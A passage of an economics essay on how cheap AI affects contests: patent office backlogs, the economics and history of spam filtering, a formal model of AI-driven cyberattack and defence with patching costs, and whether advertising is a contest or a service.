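The American backlog of unexamined applications has even shrunk, from a peak of about 838,000 in January 2025 to about 756,000 in August 2026, which is still about 17 months of filings at the 2024 rate. By April 2026, examiners had issued more first decisions in the fiscal year than the office had received applications, for the first time in nearly a decade, according to IPO's *USPTO Reports Progress on Patent Application Backlog Reduction* (2026). The smaller backlog doesn't rule out an increase in AI-written applications, because the office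 was also making examiners work through more cases.

The progress may be partly an illusion, because some of the queue seems to have moved to a later stage. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, found that the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11 per cent since January 2025. Requests for another round of examination have also risen sharply, partly because the office has been getting through new applications faster, according to Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests*.

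The office has cut training and raised examiners' workloads. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9 per cent in 2020 to 7.6 per cent in 2025, and GAO doubts that the office can reach its goal of fewer than 599,000 waiting applications before 2031 unless more examiners stay. Frakes and Wasserman's results suggest that hurried examiners will also grant more bad patents.

A surge in filings would add to this pressure. If AI drafting raised filings by 20 per cent, the office would receive about 105,000 more applications a year. It would need about 1,800 more examiners to spend as long on each application as it does now. Without them, the time per application would fall by a sixth, slightly more than it falls when an examiner is promoted.

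AI could also save examiners time. USPTO Director John Squires told lawmakers that AI tools would become examiners' "superpowers" and could produce search results in seconds instead of months, according to New Kerala's *AI to Power Major US Patent System Overhaul, Says USPTO Chief*. But Patent Progress' *GAO Report Confirms Systemic Patent Quality Issues at USPTO* (2025) reports that nearly half of examiners were dissatisfied with their search tools, and quotes a finding that the available AI tools made examination take longer. A faster search may simply give an examiner more documents to read. Examiners also complained about applicants who start with very broad claims and then send long, complicated amendments, which AI makes easier to write.

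Companies could also use AI to block other people's patents. An invention has to be new compared with everything already public, so a company could publish machine-written descriptions of millions of variations on a rival's product. This would work only if examiners found the text and it explained an invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it. Such publications could prevent some bad patents. But someone who later did the hard work of getting one of those ideas to function could lose the chance to patent it, and examiners would have much more to search.

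Even a clear rise in patents per research dollar would be hard to interpret. Hall and Ziedonis asked whether chip companies were inventing more or just patenting more of their inventions. AI makes this question harder to answer, because a company may use AI both to design better products and to write patent applications for old ideas.

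## What does the history of spam show?

Unlike a patent examiner, who must give a reason for every refusal, an email provider can block spam without explaining why to the sender. Spammers could send messages for almost nothing long before language models existed, so their contest with email providers has had time to play out. Email has survived, but at considerable cost.

Sending one more email costs the sender a tiny fraction of a cent. The recipient spends a few seconds dealing with it, but the sender has no reason to count that time. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) puts the cost of direct mail, by contrast, at $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters. About 2 per cent of recipients respond, so even at the lower price each response costs about $12, and a company has good reason to leave out people who will never buy. Spammers could pay someone less than $80 to send a million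 emails. At that price it isn't worth working out who might be interested, so the most profitable plan is to email everyone.

### 350 million emails and 28 orders

Kanich and colleagues measured how many people respond to spam by infiltrating Storm, a botnet, or network of computers that criminals had secretly taken over. Storm's operators sent instructions through intermediate machines to the computers that mailed the spam. The researchers ran eight of these intermediate machines and changed the links in the instructions that passed through them. Storm sent the spam it would have sent anyway, but anyone who clicked a changed link arrived at a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy's website.

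| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Visitors who reached the purchase page | 28 |

The copy could not take orders, so the 28 are people who tried to buy, or one for every 12.4 million emails. Two other campaigns, which offered a free electronic card or an April Fool's joke, had a much higher response rate. Roughly one person for every 220,000 emails, 541 in all, ran a program that would have infected their computer if the researchers had not replaced it.

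Mail servers refused about three quarters of the pharmacy emails, and filters caught most of the rest. In the researchers' test accounts, about one pharmacy email in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. These figures come from one campaign over a few weeks, so they don't show which service was better in general.

At $80 per million, the campaign would have cost about $27,800, or $993 per order. Sellers typically paid spammers a 40 to 50 per cent commission, so the average customer would have had to spend at least $2,000 on pills for the spammers to break even. The spammers must have had much cheaper access to Storm, perhaps because they ran it.

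The *Spamalytics* slides estimate that the researchers saw about 1.5 per cent of Storm's output. If that share holds for the 19-day pharmacy campaign, the whole network brought in about 100 orders a day, or $10,000 in daily sales at an assumed $100 an order. An IBM security expert had spoken of "millions and millions of dollars every day".

### What spam costs everyone else

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year. It put the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertised at about $200 million, using the work of computer scientists who had infiltrated spam operations. Society therefore lost about $100 for each dollar that spammers and merchants took in. The ratio would be higher if it included costs outside America, or if it used profit instead of revenue.

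Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a post by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference, divides the $20 billion into spending on technology and the cost of users' time. The second part is the number of spam emails that get past the filters multiplied by the cost of dealing with each. The post gives that number as 900,000 a day, which looks like a slip for 900 million, because 900,000 a day at even a dollar each would add only about $330 million a year.

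Suppose the number is 900 million, each email takes five seconds, and an hour is worth $25. Users then lose about $11.4 billion a year. If each email takes two seconds, they lose $4.6 billion. Nobody can measure those seconds precisely, so the $20 billion is best read as a rough magnitude. (Other writers had often cited $50 billion.)

Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that not all spam is a nuisance, because honest commercial spam is advertising that some people want to receive. Some people do respond, but 28 would-be buyers are very few compared with 82.7 million accepted emails, even if filters hid most of those emails from view.

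In the simple contest model, rivals never spend more on average than the prize is worth. Spam cost a hundred times its prize because most of the cost fell on people who weren't competing for the prize. Rao and Reiley add that the cost would have been much higher if companies had not invested in filters.

### Filters, botnets and banks

Early filters looked for suspicious words or refused email from known spammers' machines. Later ones used examples that people had already sorted. If a word turns up 20 times as often in spam as in ordinary email, the filter counts that as odds of 20 to 1 that a message containing it is spam. If the message also contains the name of the recipient's employer, which is 50 times as common in ordinary email, the odds fall to 20 to 50, or a 29 per cent chance of spam. A real filter combines thousands of such clues. When a user clicks "report spam", the provider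 can update the filter for all its other users.

Spammers adapted to each improvement in spam defenses. When mail servers began refusing mail from known spam machines, spammers moved to botnets of hijacked computers whose owners had clean records. When filters compared the text of messages, spammers wrote software that made every copy slightly different. They also sent more spam, reaching an estimated 120 billion emails a day by 2008. Kanich and colleagues judged that the defenses had changed how spammers worked without much changing the problem.

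Email providers also adopted sender authentication. The owner of an internet domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its email, and those servers add a digital signature that recipients can check. This makes it harder to forge an email from a bank, but a criminal can still register a new domain and sign messages correctly.

A more direct approach was to cut off the machines that controlled the botnets. In November 2008, after a newspaper investigation, two companies stopped connecting the Californian host McColo to the internet. Six major botnets lost contact with their operators. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* reports that delivery attempts fell by about 60 per cent. When McColo briefly regained a connection through another company, the botnets controlled from its servers started sending again within hours.

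Ordinary users noticed less of a change. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) summarises Richard Clayton's study of email arriving at a British internet provider. Total spam dropped sharply, but some recipients saw a much smaller reduction, and some filtering methods became less effective. Presumably McColo's botnets had sent a lot of the spam that those methods caught most easily. The overall drop was also temporary.

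Payment services were harder for spammers to replace than web addresses or hosting. Around 2010, computer scientists bought goods from shops that advertised through spam and traced where the money went. Three banks handled payments for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A spammer can replace a blocked web address for under a dollar, and thousands of companies host websites. A new merchant account takes days or weeks to arrange, few banks knowingly accept such customers, and nearly all Western buyers use Visa or Mastercard. The purchases show where spammers were vulnerable, but not how much spam would disappear if the card networks pressured those banks.

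Around 2010, nearly nine in ten emails were spam, according to industry counts. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, put the share at 44.99 per cent in 2025. Companies count spam differently, so the exact drop is uncertain. If both figures are roughly right, the number of spam emails for every legitimate one fell from about nine to less than one over that period. Growth in legitimate email could account for part of the fall.

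### Why email has no postage

Heer (2026) writes in *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox, Too* that it "was a mistake for the invention of email to not be coupled" with a small digital postage fee. The idea is old, and the figures from Storm make it look easy. If the sender earned $50 on each of the 28 orders, the campaign brought in $1,400, or about $4 per million emails. A stamp costing a thousandth of a cent would have made the campaign unprofitable, while someone who sends 30 emails a day would pay about ten cents a year.

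But other spam earns far more. A fraud that takes $5,000 from one recipient in 100,000 earns 5 cents an email, so the stamp would have to cost more than 5 cents to make it unprofitable. A charity with 100,000 subscribers would then pay over $5,000 for each newsletter. A criminal who controls someone else's computer might also be able to spend that person's stamps.

Other proposals replace money with computation. For each email, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle that takes a while to solve but that the recipient's computer can check instantly. Suppose spammers control a million hijacked computers that run day and night. With a one-second puzzle, they could still send 86 billion emails a day. To cut spam to 1 per cent of its 2008 level of 120 billion emails a day, each puzzle would have to take 72 seconds. That's tolerable for a person who sends 20 emails a day, since the computer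 can work for 24 minutes in the background. A company that emails a million receipts a day would need 833 computers doing nothing else, while the owners of the hijacked computers would pay for the spammers' electricity.

A refundable deposit, which the recipient keeps only if the email was unwanted, would burden newsletters less. But it would help little until most email providers adopted it, and stolen accounts would remain a problem.

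### Spam written by AI

By April 2025, AI was writing at least 51 per cent of spam, according to a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda (Barracuda, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, 2025). The study estimated the share at 14 per cent for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money. The researchers used a detector to identify AI-written emails. To judge how far to trust it, they ran it on emails sent before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They assumed that people had written practically all of these, so they counted any that the detector flagged as false alarms.

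The study included only emails that Barracuda had already detected as unwanted or malicious, so it can't show how many AI-written emails got past Barracuda's filters.

Attackers mostly used AI to fix mistakes and produce several versions of the same message. The lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that better writing makes spam harder to detect. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that a co-author, Asaf Cidon, was less concerned as long as AI-written spam remained plain text.

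Cheaper writing saves a bulk spammer very little. If someone had charged $200 to write the Storm pharmacy advertisement, the text would have cost 58 cents per million emails, while the going rate for sending a million emails was up to $80. AI makes more difference when each recipient gets an individually written message. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that personalised emails almost tripled the share of people who clicked. Personalised phishing is more a computer security topic than a part of the history of bulk spam.

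Commercial filters have so far held up well against bulk spam. In March 2016, Bitdefender's filter caught 99.99 per cent of spam without blocking any legitimate email, according to Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016). *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review June 2026* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports a similar test with 97,781 spam emails and 1,177 legitimate ones. Bitdefender scored 99.98 per cent, again with no false alarms, and eight of the ten full commercial products caught about 99.9 per cent or more. In the next test, in September, Bitdefender scored 99.994 per cent, according to *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026).

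Not all filters work well, however. In the June results, a free open-source filter caught only 68 per cent of spam and blocked 3.3 per cent of legitimate email. The makers of half the products tested kept their results private, and makers of weak products have more reason to do so. The test spam also comes largely from networks of trap addresses, which attract bulk mailings more than messages aimed at one person.

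The emails that caused the most trouble in these tests relied on someone else's good reputation. One criminal sent a false warning about a Danish web address through Jira, a widely used business service, so it had a valid signature and looked like any other Jira notification. Another probably used a stolen Microsoft 365 account.

A test at Teesside University gave much worse results. Gmail let through 86 per cent of 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4, and Outlook let through 96 per cent. Yahoo blocked 90 per cent, but it also marked 58 to 66 per cent of legitimate AI-written emails as spam, so it may have been reacting to the style more than to the fraud. The sample is small, and 63 emails don't create the mass-sending pattern that helps providers recognise a spam campaign. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $6,000 kit for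 criminals that tests scam emails against filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they get through.

### When somebody has to read everything

Spam could be contained partly because its profits were thin. When 350 million emails bring in only 28 orders, a better filter can make spam unprofitable, since halving the number of emails that arrive also halves the income. A person suing over $20,000 in unpaid wages has a much stronger reason to continue, and will not give up just because the court is slow to read the complaint.

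Bulk mailing also gives the defenders an advantage of scale. A few large providers handle email for a great many people, and a handful of reports can protect all of them from the next copy. By contrast, a judge who has read one rambling motion still has to read the next, because it concerns different facts. Software can summarise both motions, but it can't reject the second just because the first was bad.

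Rejecting a message unread is acceptable only if mistakes do little harm. The best filters blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate emails in the 2026 test, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about one in 400. An email user can tolerate that rate and can check the spam folder for mistakes. If federal courts had thrown out one in 400 of the 41,490 self-represented cases in 2025, about 100 would have ended without anyone reading the papers. Defenders could also cut off a spammer's bank or internet host, but a court can't do that to a litigant, who is acting lawfully.

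People who receive ordinary business email are somewhere in between, because they want to hear from some strangers. Heer quotes the blogger Paul Kafasis, who used to think a fairly long, well-written email was worth a look because it had taken effort to write. Now AI can produce one in seconds, and Kafasis's filters are "getting overwhelmed". Public bodies that invite comments and employers that invite applications have the same problem on a larger scale.

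Postage may suit some of these institutions better than it suits email. A fee of $20 per message would cost a newsletter with 100,000 readers $2 million an issue, but a person who files one complaint would pay only $20, and someone who files 500 would pay $10,000. A court would have to waive the fee for poor people, though, so they could still file any number of complaints for free.

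## Do cheaper attack and cheaper defence cancel out in computer security?

Spam filters are a small part of computer security, and most of the rest has the same purpose, which is to stop other people from doing harm. A bank that hires guards for its computers serves no more customers as a result. If attackers disappeared, most of the money would buy nothing, like the wages of the police in Turner's village. (There are by-products. Backups help after a fire, and a repaired program may crash less often.)

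AI has made both attacking and defending cheaper. In the simple contest model, the two would cancel out. But defenders may gain a lasting advantage, because a flaw that a programmer repairs stays repaired, unlike a lawyer's brief, which is useful only in one case.

### A model of attackers and defenders

Bono adapts the contest formula to a company that wants to prevent a breach, meaning a successful break-in. The formula is easiest to read as odds:

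odds of a breach = q₀/(1 − q₀) × h / (1 + δds)

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI, and *h* is the strength of the attack, which starts at 1. The company deploys *d* units of AI defence. How much they help depends on *s*, the warning signals the company can act on, and δ, the effectiveness of its defences.

Attackers' AI strengthens attacks, which raises *h*, and weakens defences, which lowers δ, for example by learning to evade the software that looks for intruders. Bono calls the second effect the adversarial discount, and it matters only if the company has AI defences.

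Suppose a breach would cost a company $10 million, q₀ is 20 per cent, and *s* and δ are both 1. The company buys defence until another dollar's worth would prevent only a dollar of expected losses. The "Stronger attackers" case in the table doubles *h* and halves δ.

| Situation | Units of defence | Spending on defence | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI on either side | 0 | $0 | 20% | $2,000,000 |
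| Defence costs $100,000 a unit | 3.75 | $375,000 | 5% | $875,000 |
| Defence costs $25,000 a unit | 8.75 | $218,750 | 2.5% | $468,750 |
| $25,000 a unit, stronger attackers | 17 | $425,000 | 5% | $925,000 |
| $100,000 a unit, stronger attackers | 7 | $700,000 | 10% | $1,700,000 |

The fall in price alone saves the company about $406,000. Once the attackers improve, the risk returns to 5 per cent and the company is $50,000 worse off than before the price fell. It still needs the cheaper tools, because facing the same attackers with defence at the old price would cost it $1.7 million.

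The two effects cancel exactly here because of the numbers in the example. In the model, when a company buys the best amount of defence, its breach risk is proportional to the square root of the product of h/δ and the price of defence, so cutting the price to a quarter offsets a fourfold rise in h/δ. If attackers had improved less, the company would have kept some of the gain from cheaper defence.

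Bono also compares the effects of one more unit of AI on each side. The ratio *R* is the amount by which another unit of attack raises the chance of a breach, divided by the amount by which another unit of defence lowers it:

R = h′(1 + δds)/(hδs) + |δ′|d/δ

The primes on h′ and δ′ denote the change caused by one more unit of attackers' AI. The first term comes from stronger attacks and the second from weaker defences. The second term is zero before either side has invested, and it grows with *d* because a company with more defences has more for attackers to wear down. If *R* is below 1, a unit of defence has a larger effect than a unit of attack, but the defender may not be winning, since a unit of attack may cost much less.

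The race need not escalate forever. Bono proves that there is at most one balance in which both sides invest, if extra attack AI brings diminishing returns and doesn't erode defences too quickly. If that balance is the only possible one, the two sides gradually reach it from any starting point, though their spending there can still be high.

### Warnings that protect more than one door

A company has many ways in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. If its security staff can follow up only so many alerts, ten entry points get a tenth of their attention each. The company does better if an alert about one entry point also helps it watch the others. Bono writes γ for how far this happens, from 0 to 1. With *N* entry points, each effectively gets

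(s/N) × (1 + γ(N − 1))

With ten entry points, that is a tenth of *s* when γ is 0, 55 per cent when γ is 0.5, and all of *s* when γ is 1. Bono proves that at γ = 1 the starting value of *R* does not depend on the number of entry points. The proof covers a single organisation and takes γ as given, so it leaves out the cost of connecting the alerts. Connecting them also matters less if software can process alerts from each new entry point at little extra cost.

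The paper's best-known implication, which Bono argues for but does not prove, is that when there are many companies, they would spend too much on their own defences and too little on shared warnings. Suppose criminals will attack one of two similar banks. The first spends $1 million on becoming the harder target, so the criminals turn to the second, which then spends $1 million too. Together the banks are $2 million poorer, and the criminals still attack one of them. A detailed warning from the first victim could protect every other bank, but the victim gains little from sending it.

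The first half of that conclusion is open to doubt. If both banks become hard enough to rob, some criminals will give up. Bono also cites work by Gordon and colleagues on breaches that spread between companies. In that work, each company spends too little because it ignores the protection its spending gives the others. The case for sharing warnings is stronger, since it holds whether companies spend too much or too little on protecting themselves.

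Britain is trying to supply such warnings publicly. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has £60 million for the first phase of a network called Cyber Shield, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC will provide the platform and threat information, and security companies and open-source developers will build AI agents that detect and block attacks inside organisations.

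Attackers can make shared warnings less useful by writing new malicious software for each target, since one victim's description of the software may not help the next. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that threat analysts have seen hackers do this increasingly often. However, automated attacks try many things in quick succession and leave plenty of traces. The NCSC considers them easy to detect for now, but warns that later tools may be stealthier.

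### Can a program run out of flaws?

The best argument against expecting attack and defence to cancel out is that a program contains a finite number of flaws, and fixing one stops every attacker from using it. If AI finds most of the flaws and the developers fix them, attackers with equally good AI will find few left.

Suppose a program has 1,000 unknown flaws. Each year its developers find and fix a tenth of them, and add 100 more with new code. AI then lets them find half of the flaws each year:

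| Year | Flaws at the start | Found and fixed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 2 | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| Eventually | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The developers end up with the same yearly workload as before AI, and the program has a fifth as many flaws. The first year looks alarming because they make five times the usual number of repairs, but that is also when the program improves fastest.

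The real figures for late 2026 resemble those for that first year. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on, fixed more than a thousand in October. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects discoveries to rise and then fall once developers deal with the underlying problems, as Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'*. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush.

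Several things could keep the curve from coming down. If companies use AI to write more code and add 200 flaws a year, the program in the example settles at 400 flaws instead of 200. Better models may also find kinds of flaw that earlier ones missed, so each new model could start another curve. If attackers become five times as good at finding and using the remaining flaws, 200 flaws could be as dangerous as 1,000 used to be.

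A repair, or patch, also protects only those who install it. The NCSC says that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had a patch. Some organisations run systems so old that nobody makes patches for them any more. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, which leaves those slowest to install it more exposed than before.

### The work of patching

Installing a patch quickly is risky too. In November 2026, outages hit American banks, airlines and offices. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches caused the failures at several banks and in an internal NSA communications system. The Straits Times reported that the causes were unclear but that hurried patching was likely a major factor. Yuval Itzchakov, an executive at a security company, said that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without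 full testing.

David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues in a blog post that attacks suit automation because an AI agent can tell at once whether a break-in worked and try again if it failed (summarised in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Defenders often can't tell whether an action helped, and a mistake can shut down the system they are trying to protect, so someone has to approve each defensive action and answer for it.

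Finding flaws has become much cheaper, but the cost of testing and installing repairs has not fallen as much. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. If all 4,000 worked on this full time and cost $150,000 a year each, the bank would spend $600 million a year. That would be a good investment if it left the bank safer for decades, but a much worse one if next year's models exposed more flaws and the bank had to repeat the work.

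Much of this effort goes into flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. Researchers and companies disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026, and attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of them, according to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck. Attackers surely exploited others unnoticed, but a company that could predict which flaws they would choose could avoid most of the rush.

AI also makes it easy to report flaws that don't exist, and a program's maintainers have to read the reports. Suppose a volunteer team receives 50 reports a month, 10 of them genuine, and each takes two hours to check. The team spends 10 hours for every real flaw. If AI raises this to 500 reports, 20 of them genuine, the team spends 50 hours for every real flaw and 1,000 hours a month in total, far more than most volunteers have. Unlike judges, maintainers can require a short test that makes the program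 fail and let a computer run it. This works better for crashes than for mistakes in a program's logic.

### What has happened to attacks?

For most of 2026, attacks didn't rise along with the number of known flaws. The NCSC handled 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before (National Technology, *‘Highly significant’ cyber-attacks rise by almost 50%, warns NCSC*). That is about four a week, and the rate was still roughly the same when the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke at its 2026 conference (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026). As late as 3 November, Martin wrote that experts had not seen exploitation rise as much as the number of discovered flaws.

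Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise to automated hacking tools combined with cheap, capable AI models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). These tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The coverage gives no figures for the rise.

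Businesses in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in October.

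The number of separate attacks probably rose by less than the number of reports, because when hackers break into one cloud provider, many of its customers may each have to file a report. Companies must report a breach within days of discovering it, but it may have happened much earlier. The count also leaves out banks and telecommunications firms, so it misses some attacks. Nippon.com says only that AI is thought to have played a part in many of the breaches.

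AI may have brought new attackers to Japan. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests that the language used to make Japanese companies harder for foreign hackers to attack. This is a plausible example of entry and fits the earlier evidence on personalised phishing. But language models could write good Japanese long before October 2026, so translation alone can't explain such a sudden jump.

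Figures for losses are less complete, and most predate the autumn. The 2025 ransomware attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer cost it an estimated £300 million or more, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2025). (In such attacks, criminals typically lock a company's files and demand payment.) SCL's *The Cybersecurity Trace Brief* (2025) reports that criminals named more than 6,500 victims on their websites before the end of 2025, compared with 6,129 in all of 2024. New Zealand's NCSC, by contrast, reports that potentially nationally harmful incidents there fell from 110 to 90 between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, and that direct losses reported in the fourth quarter were only NZ$3.2 million. One large breach can cost more than a small country's reported losses over several years, so totals from a short period are weak evidence of a trend.

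Money is also the wrong measure for some attacks. The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and believed that about three quarters were linked to foreign states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. A criminal may give up when an attack costs more than it brings in, but a government that wants to be able to switch off a rival's power grid has a much larger budget and may just change its methods when defences improve.

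### Has defence gained anything lasting?

The evidence so far fits a difficult transition better than a permanent cancelling out of gains. Attackers have mostly used known weaknesses, which organisations can work through and fix. Defenders would have had little chance to prepare for attacks through flaws that only the attackers' own AI could find. The NCSC's annual review similarly expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who own the systems and can change them. Chismon's warning that AI favours attackers is mainly about the short term, while automated defence remains unreliable.

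But the transition may not end soon. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the testers had planted no flaw for them to find. Models that strong could find another layer of flaws in programs that developers have just fixed. Researchers could test whether defenders are gaining ground by searching the same unchanged program with each new model. If the number of serious flaws found keeps falling, defenders are making lasting progress. If each model finds as many as the last, their work is only keeping security at its current level.

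The outcome also depends on how many new flaws companies create. Horne complains that organisations have "got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades. When a software maker releases a product early, its customers bear much of the cost of its flaws. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause. If liability led the developers in the earlier example to add 50 flaws a year instead of 100, the program would eventually settle at 100 flaws instead of 200, and its users would have half as many patches to install.

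## Is advertising a contest or a service?

A company that buys more security because attackers have improved gets nothing extra for its money, and a company that advertises only because its rivals do may get nothing extra either. But advertisements also tell people what is for sale and what it costs. The industry is large enough for the balance between contest and service to matter. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) cites a projection of $513 billion in worldwide online advertising revenue for 2025, or 63 per cent of all advertising revenue, which implies a total of about $814 billion.

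### Three views of advertising

*The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2007) groups theories of advertising into informative, persuasive and complementary views. *Advertising* (Caillaud, 2016) briefly defines all three.

On the informative view, advertisements make people aware of products and their features. Customers who know about alternatives are quicker to leave an expensive seller, so advertising makes sellers compete harder on price. Cheaper advertisements should then benefit buyers, at least until everyone is fully informed.

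On the persuasive view, advertisements change people's tastes and make them loyal to brands that hardly differ. Suppose two makers of identical soap each have half the market. If advertisements become cheaper, both run more of them and each still has half. Soap may even become more expensive, because loyal customers put up with higher prices. Alfred Marshall called such advertising "combative", as opposed to the "constructive" kind that informs people. Nicholas Kaldor added that even the information comes from an interested party, and that buyers pay for it in the price of the product whether they want it or not.

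Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy developed the complementary view, in which advertising does not change people's tastes but adds to their enjoyment of the product. A runner may like a pair of shoes more because a champion wears them in the commercial. Cheaper advertisements could increase this enjoyment, unless it comes from owning a more famous brand than the neighbours do, since not every brand can be more famous than the others.

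A single commercial can do all three things, so we can't work out from theory alone how much of the industry is a contest. But governments have sometimes restricted advertising, and we can measure the effects.

### Cigarettes and eyeglasses

The United States banned cigarette commercials on television and radio starting in January 1971. If the commercials had mainly moved smokers between brands, a ban that applied to every company would have saved them all money, working like the limit on lawyers' hours in the earlier example.

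Some of the evidence fits the view that advertising is a contest. *Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior In The Cigarette Industry* (1999) finds that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes before or after the ban, but did stimulate competition between companies before it. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) finds that smokers were more likely to stay with their usual brand after the ban.

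The companies were also willing to give up their commercials, but this is weak evidence that they wanted to escape an arms race with each other, because they had another reason. Since 1967, broadcasters had had to show one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette commercials. According to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*, these messages had cut sales by nearly 7 per cent by 1970, and the companies were prepared to stop advertising if the messages stopped too. Sales then rose by 4.1 per cent from 1971 through 1973.

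Any saving was also brief. *The impact of advertising regulation on industry* finds that spending on cigarette advertising fell sharply after the ban but passed its old level within five years. In its model, 26 per cent of the rebound came from learning, presumably about how to use magazines and other permitted media, and the rest from how competition in the industry developed. Any saving from page limits in court is likewise brief.

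Evidence from eyeglasses instead suggests that advertising can be a service. Some American states used to forbid optometrists to advertise, and the economist Lee Benham found that glasses cost $6.70, or 25 per cent, more in those states. States that banned advertising may also have protected optometrists in other ways, but the difference remained when Benham accounted for restrictions on who could enter the business. If advertisements had only moved customers between optometrists, a ban should have lowered costs and, if anything, prices.

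Results for other products vary. VoxEU's *Advertising and consumer prices* cites studies in which advertising seems to lower the prices of drugs and children's breakfast cereals but raise beer prices. *The Effect of Price Advertising and Prices* uses Massachusetts as a comparison to study what happened after the Supreme Court struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices. Shops that advertised cut the prices of the advertised bottles substantially, but other prices rose, both in those shops and in shops that didn't advertise.

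Sellers also choose what to tell people. *The Effects of Ads on Beliefs and Implications for Consumer Search* (Dubé, Morozov and colleagues, 2026) found that display advertisements in a simulated online store changed what shoppers believed about a product's price and quality, even when the text mentioned neither. The paper's model suggests that an advertiser may do best to hide the facts even when the product is better than shoppers expect.

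### Advertisements that do little for the advertiser

Many companies seem to buy more advertising than is good for them. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran large experiments on eBay's search advertisements. Advertisements that appeared when people searched for the brand's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. Without the advertisement, someone who searches for "eBay shoes" will probably click the free link to eBay instead. Advertisements on other searches attracted new and infrequent users, but most of the money went on frequent users whom the advertisements didn't influence, so the average return was negative.

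Results for television are similar. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) studied 288 brands and found that more than 80 per cent lost money on their last dollar of television advertising. Only a third made a profit on their television advertising overall.

In the contest model of an arms race, each side spends until another dollar of advertising brings in exactly a dollar, and a side that cuts back alone ends up worse off. Losing money on the last dollar is therefore not proof of an arms race, because a brand in that position could cut back alone and be richer, whatever its rivals did. Such a brand is making a mistake, unless its advertisements have slow effects that the sales figures miss.

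Strong effects wouldn't show that advertising is useful, either. If one soap maker's campaign takes 10,000 customers from the maker of an identical soap, the campaign has worked, but the customers are no better off. An advertisement with a poor return can still help the few people who learn something from it, as eBay's newer users did.

The money also isn't all lost when an advertisement fails. Most of what a company pays for a television slot or a place in search results goes to the broadcaster or the search engine. This transfer helps pay for programmes and searches that people get for free. The resources used up are the work of making and placing advertisements, whatever media companies spend competing for audiences, and the viewers' time.

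### When every advertiser has the tool

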